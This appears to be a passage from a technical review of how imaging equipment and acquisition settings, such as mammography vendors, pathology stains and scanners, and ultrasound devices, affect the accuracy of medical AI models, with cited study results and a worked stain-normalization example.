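A network trained on an equal mix of images from the three manufacturers, with the same total number of women, performed best overall, although it still did worse on GE images than the GE network. Hologic and Siemens machines have the same type of detector, with pixels 70 micrometres wide, while GE uses another type with 100-micrometre pixels. This could explain why the Hologic network worked on Siemens images, but Hickman and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the detector from that of the processing. They propose repeating the experiment on raw images.

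Density software trained on images from several manufacturers' machines may still put women in different categories depending on the machine. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports a Norwegian study of 200,000 examinations in which a commercial program put 6.7% of Hologic examinations in the densest group, compared with 3.3% of Siemens examinations. Some European guidance recommends MRI for women with extremely dense breasts, so such a difference could affect who gets an MRI. However, the women examined on Hologic machines were more likely to live in cities, which may explain part of the gap.

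### Evidence that one threshold can work

The largest multi-vendor study found little difference between machines. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, tested a product called Mia on 275,900 screening cases from Britain and Hungary, imaged on Hologic, GE, Siemens and IMS Giotto machines. They simulated replacing the second of two human readers with Mia. Recall rate, cancer detection, sensitivity and specificity were all non-inferior to ordinary double reading on every manufacturer's machines, meaning that the team could rule out a relative loss of 10% or more.

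This comparison is a lenient test of Mia, because a human still read every case and the original human decisions settled most disagreements. Disagreements rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of cases. But Mia's standalone results were also consistent across three manufacturers at the British sites. With a threshold fixed in advance, its sensitivity ranged from 76.9% to 79.9% and its specificity from 89.2% to 89.9%.

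Mia's developer, Kheiron Medical Technologies, paid for much of the study. Eight authors were its employees, three more had been employees during the work, and two were paid consultants. An outside research organisation carried out the main statistical analysis, which offers some protection against bias. The study used images from only the most common manufacturer at each site, so it can't fully separate the effects of machines from those of sites either.

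These results fit the Swiss ones better than they first appear to. Sharma and colleagues had no Philips images, and in the Swiss study the common threshold gave almost identical results on Siemens and GE. Both studies are consistent with the idea that a well-trained product can use one threshold on the types of machine it was trained on, and that problems begin with less familiar ones. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* is a partial exception, since it reports sensitivity and specificity above 90% for a research model on a mix of images that included some from Philips machines.

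### Noise, contrast and exposure

Machines differ in many ways at once, so some researchers have altered the images directly instead of comparing machines. AuntMinnieEurope's *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* (2025) describes a study in which Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center used 80 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. They simulated reduced sharpness, two kinds of noise, and contrast that was too high or too low. They simulated each fault at two levels, one that radiologists would just accept and a realistic one that they would not. Thirteen radiologists and two commercial AI systems then read the images.

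| | Original images | Acceptable faults | Unacceptable faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AI system A, AUC | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| AI system B, AUC | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Radiologists, same recall decision as on the original | – | 83% | 82% |
| AI system A, same recall decision | – | 75% | 68% |
| AI system B, same recall decision | – | 80% | 78% |

The faults lowered the AUC of both AI systems and left the radiologists' unchanged. System B still did better on the worst images than the radiologists did on the best ones, so an AI system can be sensitive to image quality and still be more accurate than a human. The radiologists also changed about one decision in six, which suggests that part of the change in the AI columns is similar in size to that of human readers. Only system A's 68% was statistically significant. Forty cancers are too few for precise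 AUCs, and Verboom's team plans a larger study.

Scores can also vary when the settings stay the same. Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, X-rayed a breast phantom containing a tumour-like mass that radiologists considered highly suspicious. They kept the image processing fixed and repeated each exposure five times. At the usual clinical settings, the program Transpara gave the mass scores from 33 to 56 on a scale of 1 to 100. Very low exposures produced noisy images and low scores, while exposures above the usual level mostly did not raise the scores further. In practice, Transpara combines four views of a patient's breasts, which may make its final result steadier than these single-view scores.

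Among real patients, exposure seems to affect AI and radiologists differently. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) analysed 28,278 mammograms using a combination of the best models from an international competition. The AI's specificity fell by 4.5 percentage points for each one-standard-deviation increase in X-ray exposure, while the radiologists' did not change significantly. When the breast was pressed harder, the radiologists' specificity fell by 1.3 points and the AI's did not change significantly. Machines set the exposure partly according to the breast, so differences between the women may explain some of the association with exposure, although the analysis adjusted for several clinical factors.

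### Chest radiographs and differences between racial groups

Direct evidence on manufacturers' processing is more limited for chest radiographs. The Cambridge images show how much processing can change the image from a single exposure, but that study did not test a diagnostic model. The two-centre COVID-19 study comes closest to direct evidence, as its models transferred only between devices with the same type of response function.

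Chest radiographs also differ in view. In a PA (posteroanterior) radiograph, the X-rays enter through the back, usually while the patient stands. When a patient is too ill to stand, staff often take an AP (anteroposterior) radiograph, in which the X-rays enter through the chest. The heart looks larger in an AP radiograph because it is farther from the detector. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for groups of images on which AI performed unevenly and found that acquisition factors such as the view defined these groups more strongly than patient characteristics did. However, the two worst groups stood out mainly for the high scores the model gave them, so the view doesn't account for all of the unevenness.

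Networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest radiographs, which radiologists cannot do. If one racial group has more AP radiographs than another, perhaps because more of its members arrive through the emergency department, a network could use the view as a clue to race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 study by William Lotter that found the view to be a major contributor to this ability. It also cites evidence that a network can predict race from the mix of grey values alone, which exposure and processing both affect. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a system that describes in words how sets of images differ, likewise attributes race prediction largely to causes outside the body. But it described such differences without removing them, so its conclusion remains a hypothesis.

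A diagnostic model does not necessarily use this ability. Some studies found that AI missed disease more often in Black patients, but Sutariya and Petersen note that such gaps tend to disappear after researchers account for age, sex and the mix of diseases. That would mean the gaps are largely due to population shift.

Sutariya and Petersen tested whether preprocessing could weaken the racial signal. They trained networks on frontal views from MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert. Evening out local contrast, which might be expected to hide some differences in processing, barely changed the AUC for predicting race from the network's internal features (0.624, compared with 0.623 without it). Cropping the image to the lungs lowered this AUC to 0.593 and barely affected diagnosis. Blanking everything outside the lungs lowered it further, to 0.566, but also reduced the diagnostic AUC from 0.742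 to 0.696. With cropping, the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on CheXpert but rose slightly on MIMIC-CXR, so a weaker racial signal did not reliably make diagnosis more equal.

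## Pathology slides: staining, slide scanners and colour correction

Pathology slides differ between laboratories even before they are scanned. Thin slices of tissue are almost transparent, so most of the colour in the image comes from dyes, which each laboratory applies in its own way. The slide scanner then adds further differences.

### From tissue to digital slide

Technicians fix the tissue, usually in formalin, to stop it decaying. They embed it in wax, cut slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and mount them on glass. They then stain most slides with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin colours cell nuclei blue, and eosin colours the rest of the tissue shades of pink. A scanner photographs the slide through a microscope lens and compresses the image, which can contain billions of pixels. AI software cuts the image into squares called tiles, often 224 or 256 pixels wide.

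Fixation time affects how the tissue takes up dye, and a thicker slice holds more dye and looks darker. Haematoxylin comes in several formulations with different hues. Laboratories also differ in the strength and age of their dyes, how long they stain each slide and how thoroughly they rinse out the excess. Tissue folds and air bubbles can appear at any laboratory. Scanners differ in colour response, resolution, compression and image-processing software, so scans of the same slide from two scanners can differ in colour, sharpness and texture.

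### Separating the stain from the scanner

The PLISM dataset contains slices of 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways, with each stain scanned on the same seven slide scanners. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) used 11 of the stains to compare variation between stains with variation between scanners. They measured the difference in colour between haematoxylin and eosin as an angle, with 0° meaning that the dyes look identical. The angle's standard deviation was 3.7° between stains and 1.9° between scanners. The strength of the staining, however, varied slightly more between scanners than between stains.

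For *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent neighbouring slices of 14 soft tissue tumours to 30 British hospital laboratories, which stained them by their usual methods. The team then scanned all the slides on three scanners. The dye colours grouped mainly by scanner, not by laboratory, which seems to contradict the PLISM result. One likely reason is that some of PLISM's stains were designed to make the two dyes look more alike or more distinct, so they vary more than the stains of ordinary laboratories. The angle also doesn't capture changes that move both colours in the same direction, as a scanner's colour processing might.

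Scanner differences alone can make AI much less accurate. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) was an early test of networks trained to find dividing cells, using 200 breast tumours and four scanners. The average F1 score was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when they came from different ones. Each scanner's images showed different tumours, because the data came from the MIDOG challenge, so differences between the tumours may explain some of the gap. The *Multi-Scanner Canine Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Histopathology Dataset* (2023) avoids that problem because each of its 44 dog skin tumour samples was scanned on five machines. A network trained to outline the tumours still did considerably worse on some scanners than on the one it was trained on.

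### Site signatures in The Cancer Genome Atlas

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a large public collection of tumour data, and many pathology models have been trained on its slides. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined the traces that contributing hospitals leave in these images. *Biased data, biased AI* later measured how easy such traces are to detect, using 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on everyday photographs identified a slide's institution with 70% accuracy, compared with more than 86% for features from a network of the same design trained to classify cancers in TCGA.

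Some of that accuracy may come from differences between the cancers. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each site code in TCGA stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A network that recognises the cancer type can therefore rule out most of the codes. The overlap between site and cancer type also makes shortcut learning easy.

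### Foundation models and the medical centre

A pathology foundation model turns each tile into several hundred to a few thousand numbers, called features. Developers usually keep the model frozen (they don't retrain it) and train a small classifier on the features for each new task. If the features contain information about which hospital made the slide, every classifier built on them can use it.

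The robustness index measures whether tissue type or hospital has more influence on the features. For each tile, it looks at the tiles with the most similar features and counts two kinds. SO is the number with the same tissue class from another centre, and OS is the number with another class from the same centre:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

With 80 tiles of the first kind and 20 of the second, the index is 0.8. It would approach 1 for a model completely unaffected by the centre.

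*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced an earlier form of the index, in which a value above 1 meant that a model's features reflected biology more than the medical centre. Only one of ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from the features of all but one of the ten models. When classifiers built on the models got a cancer type wrong, it was often because images of different cancers from the same centre were similar.

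*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 20 models and 34 centres. The index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and the less robust models could cause serious diagnostic errors.

Chai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 14 types of soft tissue tumour apart, using slides from one London hospital. They then tested them on other slides from that hospital and on 813 slides from an archive of 74 institutions' work, all scanned on one type of machine. On the outside slides, average accuracy across the tumour types fell from 94% to 84% with the foundation model UNI-v2, from 93% to 87% with TITAN, from 91% to 74% with CONCH-v1.5 and from 82% to 47% with a conventional network. The outside slides came from different patients, so some of these drops may reflect harder cases.

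Adding 121 outside slides to the 835 training slides significantly improved results on the outside test set for three of the six foundation models and for the conventional network. A hospital may therefore be able to recover part of the lost performance with a modest number of labelled slides from other laboratories.

### The same slides on five scanners

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines. They tested 13 foundation models and a network trained on everyday photographs. For each model, they trained classifiers on TCGA slides to predict tumour grade and the status of three proteins that guide treatment.

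The AUC was mostly similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted, so a threshold set on one scanner would not work reliably on another, as in the mammography studies. Agreement between classifications across the five scanners, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85 depending on the model and task.

The team also compared each slide's features from one scanner with those of all slides scanned on another, looking for the most similar. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, the closest match was the same slide 81.8% of the time with CONCHv1.5 but only 25.8% with Phikon-v2. Matching between two Hamamatsu scanners of the same model was almost perfect with every network.

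The network trained on photographs was poor at matching slides and at diagnosis because its features differed little between patients. They also changed little between scanners, which made the network appear very stable by one measure. Among the useful models, CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were the most consistent, though not the best at the prediction tasks. Thiringer and colleagues suggest that training on varied images and captions from medical publications made these two models less sensitive to scanner differences.

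Larger models are not reliably more robust. Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relationship between robustness and a model's size, age or amount of training data. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) found that foundation models withstood simulated image changes better than older networks, but that mid-sized models matched or outperformed larger ones. Kömen's team, however, found a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and the robustness index. Their test covered differences between whole centres, including staining, so training on more slides may help with those differences without making a model insensitive to scanners.

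### Blood cells under the microscope

Blood smears use different dyes from tissue slides and show individual cells. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, tested 15 frozen encoders (networks that turn images into features) on four public collections of white blood cell images. They trained classifiers on one collection to recognise five cell types, then tested them on all four.

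Macro-F1 scores, which give each cell type equal weight, were between 0.98 and 0.997 on new images from the first collection, but between 0.25 and 0.70 on the other three. The models' ranking also changed. DinoBloom-L, a model made for blood cells, came first on the original collection but tenth on MLL23, even though MLL23 had been part of its training data. A smaller version, DinoBloom-B, correctly labelled only 16% of lymphocytes in MLL23 and labelled 57% as neutrophils, another type of white cell.

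The classifiers also became overconfident. Their average calibration error, the gap between their confidence scores and their actual accuracy, rose from 0.004 to 0.35, so a hospital could not rely on low confidence scores to detect the failures.

A simple classifier identified the source collection from the features with 99.7% accuracy on average, compared with 89.1% for the cell type, even when every collection had the same mix of cells. Simulated stain changes did not reproduce the failure, so colour alone is unlikely to explain it. The largest measurable change was a shift in the features' average values.

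Re-centring the features at the new site to correct for acquisition shift can reduce performance when the patients' mix of cells also differs. In realistic samples dominated by neutrophils, it lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 to 0.08 because the average mostly described neutrophils. A version that first estimated each cell's type and gave the types equal weight raised macro-F1 by 0.059 on average.

The drops can't be attributed to scanners alone, because the collections also differ in patients, laboratories and staining. The scores on the original collection may also be too high, because the study split the data by image, so cells from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets. *Retrieval-Augmented Vision Foundation Models for Robust Leukemia Cell Classification* (2026) found a similar gap for CLIP, a general-purpose model, which was 100% accurate on a random split within the training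 collections and 63% accurate on collections not used in training.

### How stain normalization works

Stain normalization recolours a slide to match a reference slide. It would be simple if each dye added a fixed amount of colour to a pixel, but dyes absorb light, so their effects multiply. If one layer of dye lets through half the light, two layers let through a quarter. Taking a logarithm turns this multiplication into addition:

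OD = −log(I / I₀)

I is the pixel's brightness in one colour channel, I₀ is the brightness of clear glass (usually 255), and OD is the optical density. Doubling the amount of dye doubles the optical density. With red, green and blue channels, each pixel has three optical densities, and they are approximately a sum of the contributions of the two dyes:

OD ≈ c(H) × s(H) + c(E) × s(E)

Here s(H) and s(E) are the colours of haematoxylin and eosin, each written as three numbers, and c(H) and c(E) are the amounts of each dye in the pixel. For a whole slide, the optical densities form a matrix that is approximately the product of a matrix of dye colours and a matrix of dye amounts. Many pairs of matrices have nearly the same product, so each method needs an assumption to choose between them.

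The Macenko method, published in 2009, assumes that some pixels contain almost pure haematoxylin and others almost pure eosin. It works in five steps:

1. Convert the pixels to optical density and discard those that are nearly clear.
2. Find the plane that best fits the remaining pixels, using singular value decomposition. Any mixture of two dyes lies in a single plane.
3. Measure each pixel's direction in that plane. The mixtures spread out like a fan, with haematoxylin at one edge and eosin at the other. The method takes directions near the edges, typically the 1st and 99th percentiles, as the dye colours, so that a few odd pixels have little influence.
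4. Calculate how much of each dye every pixel contains, using least squares.
5. Scale the amounts to match the reference slide, replace the dye colours with the reference's colours, and convert back to brightness.

### One pixel through the Macenko method

Suppose the first three steps give haematoxylin the colour (0.60, 0.75, 0.28) and eosin the colour (0.30, 0.92, 0.25). A purple pixel has red, green and blue values of (120, 76, 170). Its red optical density is −ln(120/255) = 0.75, and its green and blue optical densities are 1.21 and 0.41.

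Least squares gives about 1.0 unit of haematoxylin and 0.5 of eosin. For the red channel, these amounts give 1.0 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.75, as expected.

The method then compares how strongly each stain appears on the two slides, using a high percentile of the stain's amounts (Schoenpflug and colleagues use the 95th). If that value for haematoxylin is 2.0 on the new slide and 1.0 on the reference, the method halves the pixel's haematoxylin from 1.0 to 0.5. If the eosin values are 1.0 and 1.2, the pixel's eosin rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

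If the reference colours are (0.65, 0.70, 0.30) for haematoxylin and (0.35, 0.90, 0.26) for eosin, the new red optical density is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.535, which gives a red value of 255 × exp(−0.535) = 149. The same calculation for green and blue gives a paler purple pixel, (149, 105, 188).

### Where normalization breaks

Blood, dead tissue and natural pigments have colours that are not mixtures of haematoxylin and eosin. They can distort the estimated dye colours, and recolouring can make them look unrealistic. If a tile has almost no nuclei, the colour at the edge of its range of colours is no longer haematoxylin, but the method still treats it as haematoxylin. Estimating the dye colours from several parts of the slide reduces this risk. Colour correction cannot restore detail lost to a scanner's optics or compression.

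The older Reinhard method adjusts the image's overall colour without separating the dyes. It converts the image to a colour space with one channel for lightness and two for hue, then shifts and stretches each channel to match the reference's mean and standard deviation. The method is simple, but it assumes that both images contain a similar mix of tissue. A tumour packed with nuclei really is bluer than the fat around it, and matching it to a pinker reference removes part of that difference. According to *FedStain* (2026), means and standard deviations also describe real stain distributions poorly, because these distributions are often lopsided, with many extreme values.

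The Vahadane method uses the same equation as Macenko but requires the amounts of dye to be non-negative and favours solutions in which each pixel contains mostly one dye. This works better for blue nuclei on a pink background than for areas where both dyes are strong. Like Macenko, it cannot represent a third colour separately.

Neural methods learn the conversion from examples. StainGAN uses unpaired image translation, which learns one laboratory's style without needing images of the same tissue from both laboratories. StainNet is a smaller, faster network trained to imitate such a conversion. Chai and colleagues note that such generative methods preserve tissue structure better than classical ones but need large training sets and tend to work poorly on slides from new sources.

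The choice of reference also affects model performance. Schoenpflug and colleagues recoloured slides from 738 people with bowel cancer to match four PLISM references, one with weak staining, one with strong staining, one with very similar dye colours and one with very distinct dye colours. They then ran 306 models that predict microsatellite instability, a DNA repair defect that affects the choice of treatment. Across the original slides and the four recoloured versions, the gap between a model's best and worst AUC ranged from 0.007 to 0.079.

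Most changes in AUC were small. The median change was a slight gain for the strongly stained reference and a loss of less than 0.01 for each of the other three. But the reference with similar dye colours lowered one model's AUC by almost 0.08, probably because it made nuclei harder to tell from their surroundings. Models built on Virchow2 were less stable than those built on two other foundation models, although Virchow2 had done best in the first robustness index study. A model that scores well for robustness to hospital differences can therefore still be sensitive to a particular change in stain.

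### Stain augmentation

Augmentation changes the training images instead of the hospital's slides. Stain augmentation separates the dyes as above, randomly changes the amount of each, and converts the result back to an RGB image. Increasing haematoxylin by 20% and reducing eosin by 20% changes the example pixel from (120, 76, 170) to (110, 72, 165). The network is trained on many such versions with the same diagnosis, so it learns to rely less on the exact colour.

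Simpler colour augmentation shifts hue and saturation without separating the dyes. RandStainNA combines normalization and augmentation by matching images to randomly varied colour statistics instead of a single reference. These methods help only if their random range covers the colours at the new hospital. Developers have to add blur separately to imitate a scanner's loss of sharpness.

### Normalization against augmentation

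*Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (Tellez, Litjens and colleagues, 2019) is the classic comparison of these two methods. The team trained networks on slides from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands for four tasks: finding dividing cells, finding cancer in lymph nodes, finding prostate epithelium and sorting tissue types in bowel cancer. They tested the networks on nine sets of slides with different staining, eight of them from other laboratories. They ran each of 152 experiments five times, training 760 networks in total.

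The table shows the mean AUC over the nine test sets. The second column of results is for models trained on images with added changes in shape, blur, noise, brightness and contrast, and the third is for models trained with those changes plus light stain augmentation.

| Normalization | Rotation and mirroring only | Plus blur, noise, brightness and similar changes | Plus light stain augmentation |
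|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.672 | 0.716 | 0.949 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 0.863 | 0.939 | – |
| Macenko | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.915 |
| Matching colours through detected nuclei | 0.867 | 0.911 | 0.933 |
| Neural style transfer | 0.733 | 0.856 | 0.947 |
| Neural network that learned to undo colour changes | 0.918 | 0.933 | 0.946 |

Normalization usually helped a great deal when the networks were trained without stain augmentation. With stain augmentation, they did as well on unnormalized slides as on normalized ones, so normalization was unnecessary. The differences between 0.946, 0.947 and 0.949 are too small to show that the neural versions of normalization did harm.

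The Macenko method worsened performance in some cases. On prostate slides that Radboud had stained and scanned differently from the training slides, adding Macenko to light stain augmentation lowered the AUC from 0.957 to 0.816. Tellez and colleagues suspect that classical methods such as Macenko hide useful features. Macenko also took nearly two hours to normalize a slide, compared with 26 minutes for their own network.

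Without colour correction, the average AUC on lymph node slides from Utrecht was 0.41, worse than guessing, although it varied widely between runs. Light stain augmentation raised it to 0.97. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes Utrecht's tiles as much more purple than Radboud's in the same public collection, CAMELYON17.

### Colour correction with foundation models

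These networks learned from one laboratory's slides, whereas foundation models have had far more varied training. Most developers also can't apply stain augmentation to the foundation model, the part that matters most, because they receive it frozen and train only the classifier. Many therefore use slides without any colour correction.

Normalization can still help. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) compared normalized and unnormalized versions of a bowel cancer collection. Pathology foundation models averaged 94.0% balanced accuracy with normalization and 86.9% without it.

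*Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) found less consistent results with three foundation models and three outside test sets. Normalization raised accuracy in seven of the nine combinations of model and test set, in one case from 78% to 88%. But with UNI, the most accurate model on unnormalized slides, normalization lowered accuracy on two of the three sets, once from 72% to 59%. A hospital would have to test normalization with its own model and slides before using it.

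Normalization may also remove useful information. In *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025), the Macenko method made features less specific to individual slides, as intended, but also slightly less specific to diseases. Kömen's team still found that performance dropped between centres after combining stain normalization with a statistical correction of the features.

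Some newer methods adapt the foundation model itself, using real differences between slides instead of simulated colours. SPECTRA, the method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, trains a small set of added parameters on PLISM. The training makes features of the same spot of tissue more similar across stains and scanners, and features of different spots less similar. This raised the average robustness index of each of the seven models tested, from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar rise, from 0.72 to 0.87 on average across ten models.

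SPECTRA used the robustness index to decide when to stop training, so its reported gains on that index are probably somewhat inflated. It also tested the models on stains and scanners left out of training, where they had to pick the matching tile from 256 candidates. The success rate rose from 75–98% to over 99% across scanners, and from 56–83% to 88–93% across stains. The stain task is harder partly because the slices come from neighbouring layers of tissue and don't contain exactly the same cells.

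Accuracy on most diagnostic benchmarks improved or barely changed, but calibration worsened for several of the models. A hospital adopting one of these models would still need to check the decision thresholds on its own scanner.

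## Ultrasound: the operator and the device

An ultrasound operator chooses which slice of the body to record by moving a probe over the skin, so two operators examining the same patient can record different anatomy. A pathology slide, by contrast, contains the same tissue whichever scanner photographs it. The ultrasound machine then affects how the recorded anatomy looks. Operator and machine differences are both forms of acquisition shift. Software can adjust an image's appearance, but it can't recover anatomy that the operator never recorded.

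### How an ultrasound image forms

The probe sends short pulses of sound into the body and picks up the echoes from boundaries between tissues. The machine converts each echo's delay into a depth, assuming sound travels at about 1,540 metres per second, so it places an echo that returns after 65 microseconds at a depth of 5 cm. Stronger echoes appear brighter.

The operator decides where to place the probe, how to angle it and how hard to press. Pressing can flatten soft tissue. The operator also sets the image depth, the gain (how much the machine amplifies the echoes) and the focus (the depth at which the beam is narrowest). *MonoUNet*, a study of knee cartilage (Kimbowa, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), notes that even a slight tilt of the probe can make part of the cartilage's edge disappear or seem to move.

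The machine combines the signals from the probe's many small elements, a step called beamforming. It also smooths speckle, the grainy pattern that forms when echoes from tiny structures overlap. Manufacturers rarely document these steps. Finally, the machine compresses the signal, because the strongest echoes are far too strong to show on the same screen as the weakest. It converts each echo's amplitude A to decibels relative to the strongest echo:

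level = 20 × log₁₀(A / A(max))

The screen shows only the levels within a chosen range, from white at 0 dB to black at the bottom of the range. An echo with a hundredth of the maximum amplitude has a level of −40 dB. It appears black with a range of 40 dB but at a third of full brightness with a range of 60 dB.

Byra, Sznajder and colleagues (2018) isolated the effect of this setting in *Impact of ultrasound image reconstruction method on breast lesion classification*. They computed images from the raw signals of 251 breast tumours using three ranges, and trained classifiers to tell malignant tumours from benign ones. The table gives the AUC.

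| Training images | Tested at 40 dB | Tested at 50 dB | Tested at 60 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 0.843 | 0.772 | 0.729 |
| 50 dB | 0.731 | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| 60 dB | 0.711 | 0.759 | 0.801 |
| All three | 0.854 | 0.826 | 0.828 |

The patients, views and probe were the same throughout, so the compression caused the drops. Rescaling the brightness afterwards could not fully undo them, because a narrow range erases faint echoes by turning them black. Doctors often adjust this setting, so two operators can produce different-looking images on the same machine.

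### Heart images from six datasets

In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) studied networks that outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. They trained one network on each of five datasets and tested each network on all five and on a sixth, Consensus, which had no training images. The table shows the Dice scores.

| Trained on | Unity | Consensus | CAMUS | EchoNet-Dynamic | EchoNet-Pediatric | HMC-QU |
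|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| CAMUS | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| EchoNet-Dynamic | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| EchoNet-Pediatric | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| HMC-QU | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

Some of these scores would have been much lower without careful cropping. A heart ultrasound image is fan-shaped, and datasets differ in how the fan sits in the frame and what surrounds it. Elyasi and colleagues blanked everything outside the fan, cropped the image to it and resized the result without stretching. This raised the HMC-QU network's score on EchoNet-Dynamic from 0.296 to 0.777 and the Unity network's score on CAMUS from 0.599 to 0.812, but it did not help for every pair of datasets.

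The team then tried to predict how much accuracy a network would lose on a new dataset. For each test image, they calculated hundreds of features describing its brightness, texture, sharpness and geometry, and measured how far these were from those of the training images. They combined these distances with the network's score on its own dataset and the size of its training set. For pairs of datasets left out of the fitting, the predictions explained 61% of the variation in accuracy loss, with an average error of 0.08. When the team left out every result from one training dataset, the share explained fell to 48%.

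The most useful predictor was the distance from a test image to the most similar training images, followed by how far the ventricle lay from its usual position in the frame. A hospital would need an outline of the ventricle to measure its position. Predictions made without any features of the ventricle or the fan still explained 42–48% of the variation. These figures come from only 25 combinations of training and test datasets, and the CAMUS network accounts for five of the six largest losses.

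### Brightness, contrast and the manufacturer

Z-score normalization, which standardizes brightness and contrast, barely made the datasets harder to tell apart. A simple classifier identified an image's dataset with 97.1% balanced accuracy before normalization and 96.8% after it. When Elyasi and colleagues grouped the images by manufacturer as well as dataset, their predictions explained 57% of the variation in the loss with or without normalization. The main differences were in texture, sharpness and geometry, which rescaling brightness and contrast leaves largely intact. However, the comparison covered only the features used for prediction, not networks retrained on normalized images, so rescaling might still help a particular network.

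The effect of the manufacturer was harder to isolate because only three datasets recorded which manufacturer's machine produced each image. All the CAMUS images came from GE machines, while Unity and Consensus contained mostly Philips images and some from GE. Unity's GE images resembled its Philips images more than they resembled the GE images in CAMUS. A network trained only on Unity's Philips images scored 0.92 on Philips and 0.89 on GE, a much smaller drop than most of those between datasets.

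The manufacturer may matter less than the other differences between datasets, but the evidence is thin. Unity's test set included only 16 GE images, and Consensus had two. CAMUS supplied more than 90% of the GE images, all from one hospital, one scanner model and one probe. Any pattern in the GE images could therefore be due to that hospital or to the way it exported its files.

The effects of operators and devices can be just as hard to separate. *Robust Cross-Domain Generalization Using Unlabeled Target Data with Source-Domain Supervision* (2026) uses two sets of wrist scans from children in Edmonton. An experienced sonographer made the first set with a Philips probe, and three medical students made the second two years later with a TeleMED device. A drop in accuracy from the first set to the second could come from the students, the device or both.

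### The same patients on cart and handheld machines

Hospital ultrasound machines are usually mounted on carts and cost $50,000 to $200,000. Handheld probes that connect to a phone or tablet cost $700 to $5,000, but they have fewer elements and less processing power, and their images tend to be noisier.

Kimbowa and colleagues had images of 71 healthy people's knees, taken at the same visit with a GE cart machine and a Clarius handheld. Four existing networks trained on images from the cart machine had average Dice scores of 91–93% on the handheld images and 43–90% on images from another site, which used a portable machine also made by GE. Performance therefore fell more at another site than on a handheld, but the handheld test was easier. The 71 people also belonged to the cart dataset, so the networks had probably trained on images of the same knees. The team's own network, which relies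 more on the structure of edges than on brightness, scored 93–95% on all the test sets.

In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) found a much larger loss of accuracy with a $1,350 handheld scanner. They trained a network on hospital images to measure fetal head circumference. The same sonographer scanned each woman with both the handheld and a hospital machine on the same day. The network's average error was 2.34 mm on new images from the original hospital dataset. On the handheld images, its measurements differed from the hospital measurements by 16.12 mm, or about 5% of the average head circumference.

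Only part of that difference comes from the network. Its error was 10.48 mm when compared with a person's tracing of the same handheld image. In ten cases, the sonographer had also measured the head by hand on the handheld image, and those measurements differed from the hospital's by 14.38 mm on average, compared with 12.69 mm for the network. Even one person scanning the same fetus twice on the same day may not capture the same slice of the head. Squashing the tall handheld images during preprocessing to fit the network's wide input format raised the error to 49.45 mm.

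The network drew the head slightly smaller than the sonographer did in all ten cases. Adding a constant to the network's measurements reduced the disagreement between the two from 8.12 to 3.49 mm, but worsened agreement with the hospital measurements. Retraining on up to 27 handheld images brought no significant improvement, and retraining on only two made the network worse. The main results cover 18 cases. Gao and colleagues excluded another ten because the tracing and the hospital record differed by more than 10%, which they took to mean that the record belonged to a different image. If some of those records did belong to the same image, the real error is larger than reported.

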